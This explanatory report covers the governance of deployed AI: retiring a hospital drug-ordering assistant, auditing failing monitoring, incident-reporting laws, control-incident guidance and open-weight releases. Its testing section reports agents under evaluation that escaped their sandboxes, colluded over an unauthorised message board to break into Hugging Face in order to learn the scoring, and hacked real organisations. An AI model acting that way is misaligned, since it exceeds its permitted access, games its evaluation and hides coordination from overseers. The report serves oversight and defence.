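The hospital can estimate the gap in advance. Suppose a nurse takes two minutes to check a draft but six to write an order from scratch. Without the assistant, 100,000 orders a year would take about 6,700 more hours, or roughly four full-time staff. If the hospital retires the assistant before hiring them, tired nurses will make new mistakes.

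To retire the assistant safely, the hospital first lists everyone who depends on it and any other software that reads its output. The hospital then announces a date, retrains staff, and withdraws the assistant one ward at a time while watching the error rate. After the last ward, it cancels the assistant's login to the pharmacy software, since an attacker could use a forgotten login. It keeps the logs for as long as a patient could bring a claim, and has the vendor delete its copies of patient data.

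### How failing monitoring shows

A hospital can have logs, alarms and a monitoring plan and still miss a dangerous fault. An auditor can look for a few signs.

The most common monitoring failure may be an alarm that nobody is responsible for acting on. One NIST workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The auditor can pick 50 past alarms and check whether each has a name, a decision and a time recorded beside it. If 30 have none of these, staff have probably stopped reading the alarms. Months without any alarm are also suspicious, because the alarm itself may have broken. Planting a fault will show whether it still works.

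Some complaints may also be missing from the log, because patients tell the complaints office, nurses tell each other, and doctors phone the pharmacy. If the complaints office received a dozen letters about wrong doses in the past year and only three of them appear in the assistant's log, the official error rate is too low.

Silent model updates are harder to notice because the vendor's service keeps the same name and price. To detect them, the hospital can send the same 500 letters through the assistant every night. If three or four orders usually differ from the previous night's and one morning 40 do, something has changed. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any update is better protection, but the hospital could use the nightly test to check whether the vendor is keeping to it.

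### Who has to report an incident

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated authority. Normally, only incident reporting has a legal deadline.

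| Law | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar incidents | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
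| EU, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Provider to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
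| China, cybersecurity incidents | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | Network operator to the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure, to its regulator and the police |
| China, generative AI services | Illegal content | Provider to the competent authorities | No fixed number of hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety incidents, as part of risk management | Provider of a model above the compute threshold to the Minister of Science and ICT | None for a single incident |

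China has the shortest incident-reporting deadlines, but they come from general cybersecurity rules and apply to an AI failure only if it damages networks, systems or data. South Korea's Act requires the largest providers to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results of their risk management. This submission is closer to a periodic report than to an immediate incident notice.

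These laws would treat a fatal overdose at the hospital differently. California would not count it as catastrophic, because its law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the hospital would have to tell the vendor immediately, and the vendor would have 10 days to report the death. If the assistant were legally a medical device, the vendor would report the death under medical device rules instead.

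Most of these duties begin only after serious harm. But nurses stop 90 of the 100 dangerous drafts a year that the hospital tolerates, so a log of actual overdoses would leave out those 90. The hospital should record these near-misses even though no regulator asks for them.

The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors poorly and learns late, or never, may not break the reporting rule. Reporting duties therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor, as they are in the EU and South Korea.

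Regulators have yet to work out what to do with incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) includes how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. At the federal level, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 that drew more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating the agency's guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users divide responsibility. Until that division is clear, the hospital and its vendor would do well to agree in their contract who investigates incidents and who reports them.

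### Incidents during testing

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

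Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. Many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred, which would mean that the companies' monitoring missed most of them.

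It is doubtful whether the reporting laws cover such events. In California, an escape that injures nobody is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance with a wider definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If the hospital's assistant obeyed a forger's hidden instruction,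 that would not be a control incident, because an attacker had instructed the action.

The ten practices follow an incident from start to finish:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
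| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The advice on preparation is the most concrete. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on single-use infrastructure, and limit its network access to approved addresses. They should look for places where agents could leave messages for each other, which is directly relevant to the Hugging Face case. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up, and have a fast way to terminate the agents. Outsiders should have a way to report incidents, since the victim may notice a break-in before the developer does.

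The agencies tell developers to write their own criteria for how severe an incident is, and common severity scores have yet to be developed. This is an important gap because two companies could give the same escape very different grades, and the lower grade would justify a weaker response.

According to Johnson, the guidance cautions against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor agents. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely on them almost entirely, because the tests generate too much data for people to read. People cannot read everything, but an AI monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. Developers can use AI monitors to sort the logs, have people read the flagged parts and a random sample of the rest, and add network blocks that work even if every monitor fails.

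Johnson adds that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This makes good sense for restarting, but a developer should let the engineer on duty pause a project first and tell the executives afterwards, because agents can do a lot of damage while the engineer waits for an executive to decide.

### Models that nobody can recall

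All the measures so far require that somebody can withdraw the system. When Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it could cut off every user because the model ran on servers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option because anyone may have a copy. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract". The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

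A simple comparison shows how much this matters for the decision to release:

expected harm = harm per month × months until the misuse stops

Suppose criminals find a harmful use for a model. If the model is closed and its developer notices and blocks the use in two weeks, the harm lasts about half a month. If the model is open and stays useful to criminals for three years, the harm lasts 36 months, or 72 times as long. To show that the total expected harm is the same, the open model's developer would need to show that the harm per month, weighted by its likelihood, is 1/72 as large. The real ratio depends on how fast the closed model's developer reacts and how soon the open model becomes obsolete.

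Tests before an open release have to cover what people could do with the model later. Testers should remove its refusals, train it further on harmful material and connect it to the best available tools, because others will do the same after release. They should also leave a margin for tools that do not exist yet. The decision to release should not rely on filters and account bans on the developer's own service.

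According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. NIST's testing centre completed its assessment after the release, so the assessment could help buyers choose but could no longer affect the release. A developer can reduce the risk of releasing open weights by first offering a model only through its own service, monitoring how people use it for several months, and publishing the weights if it finds nothing alarming. This delays the benefits, and some misuse will appear only after the weights are published, but the developer can still withdraw the model during the monitoring period.

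Open weights also have advantages for a deployer. If the hospital runs an open model on its own servers, no vendor can silently update it or switch it off, and outside researchers can examine its inner workings. But the hospital then has to do the vendor's share of the monitoring, including watching for newly discovered flaws. It also has to set its own retirement date, because the model will keep running after its developer stops fixing it.
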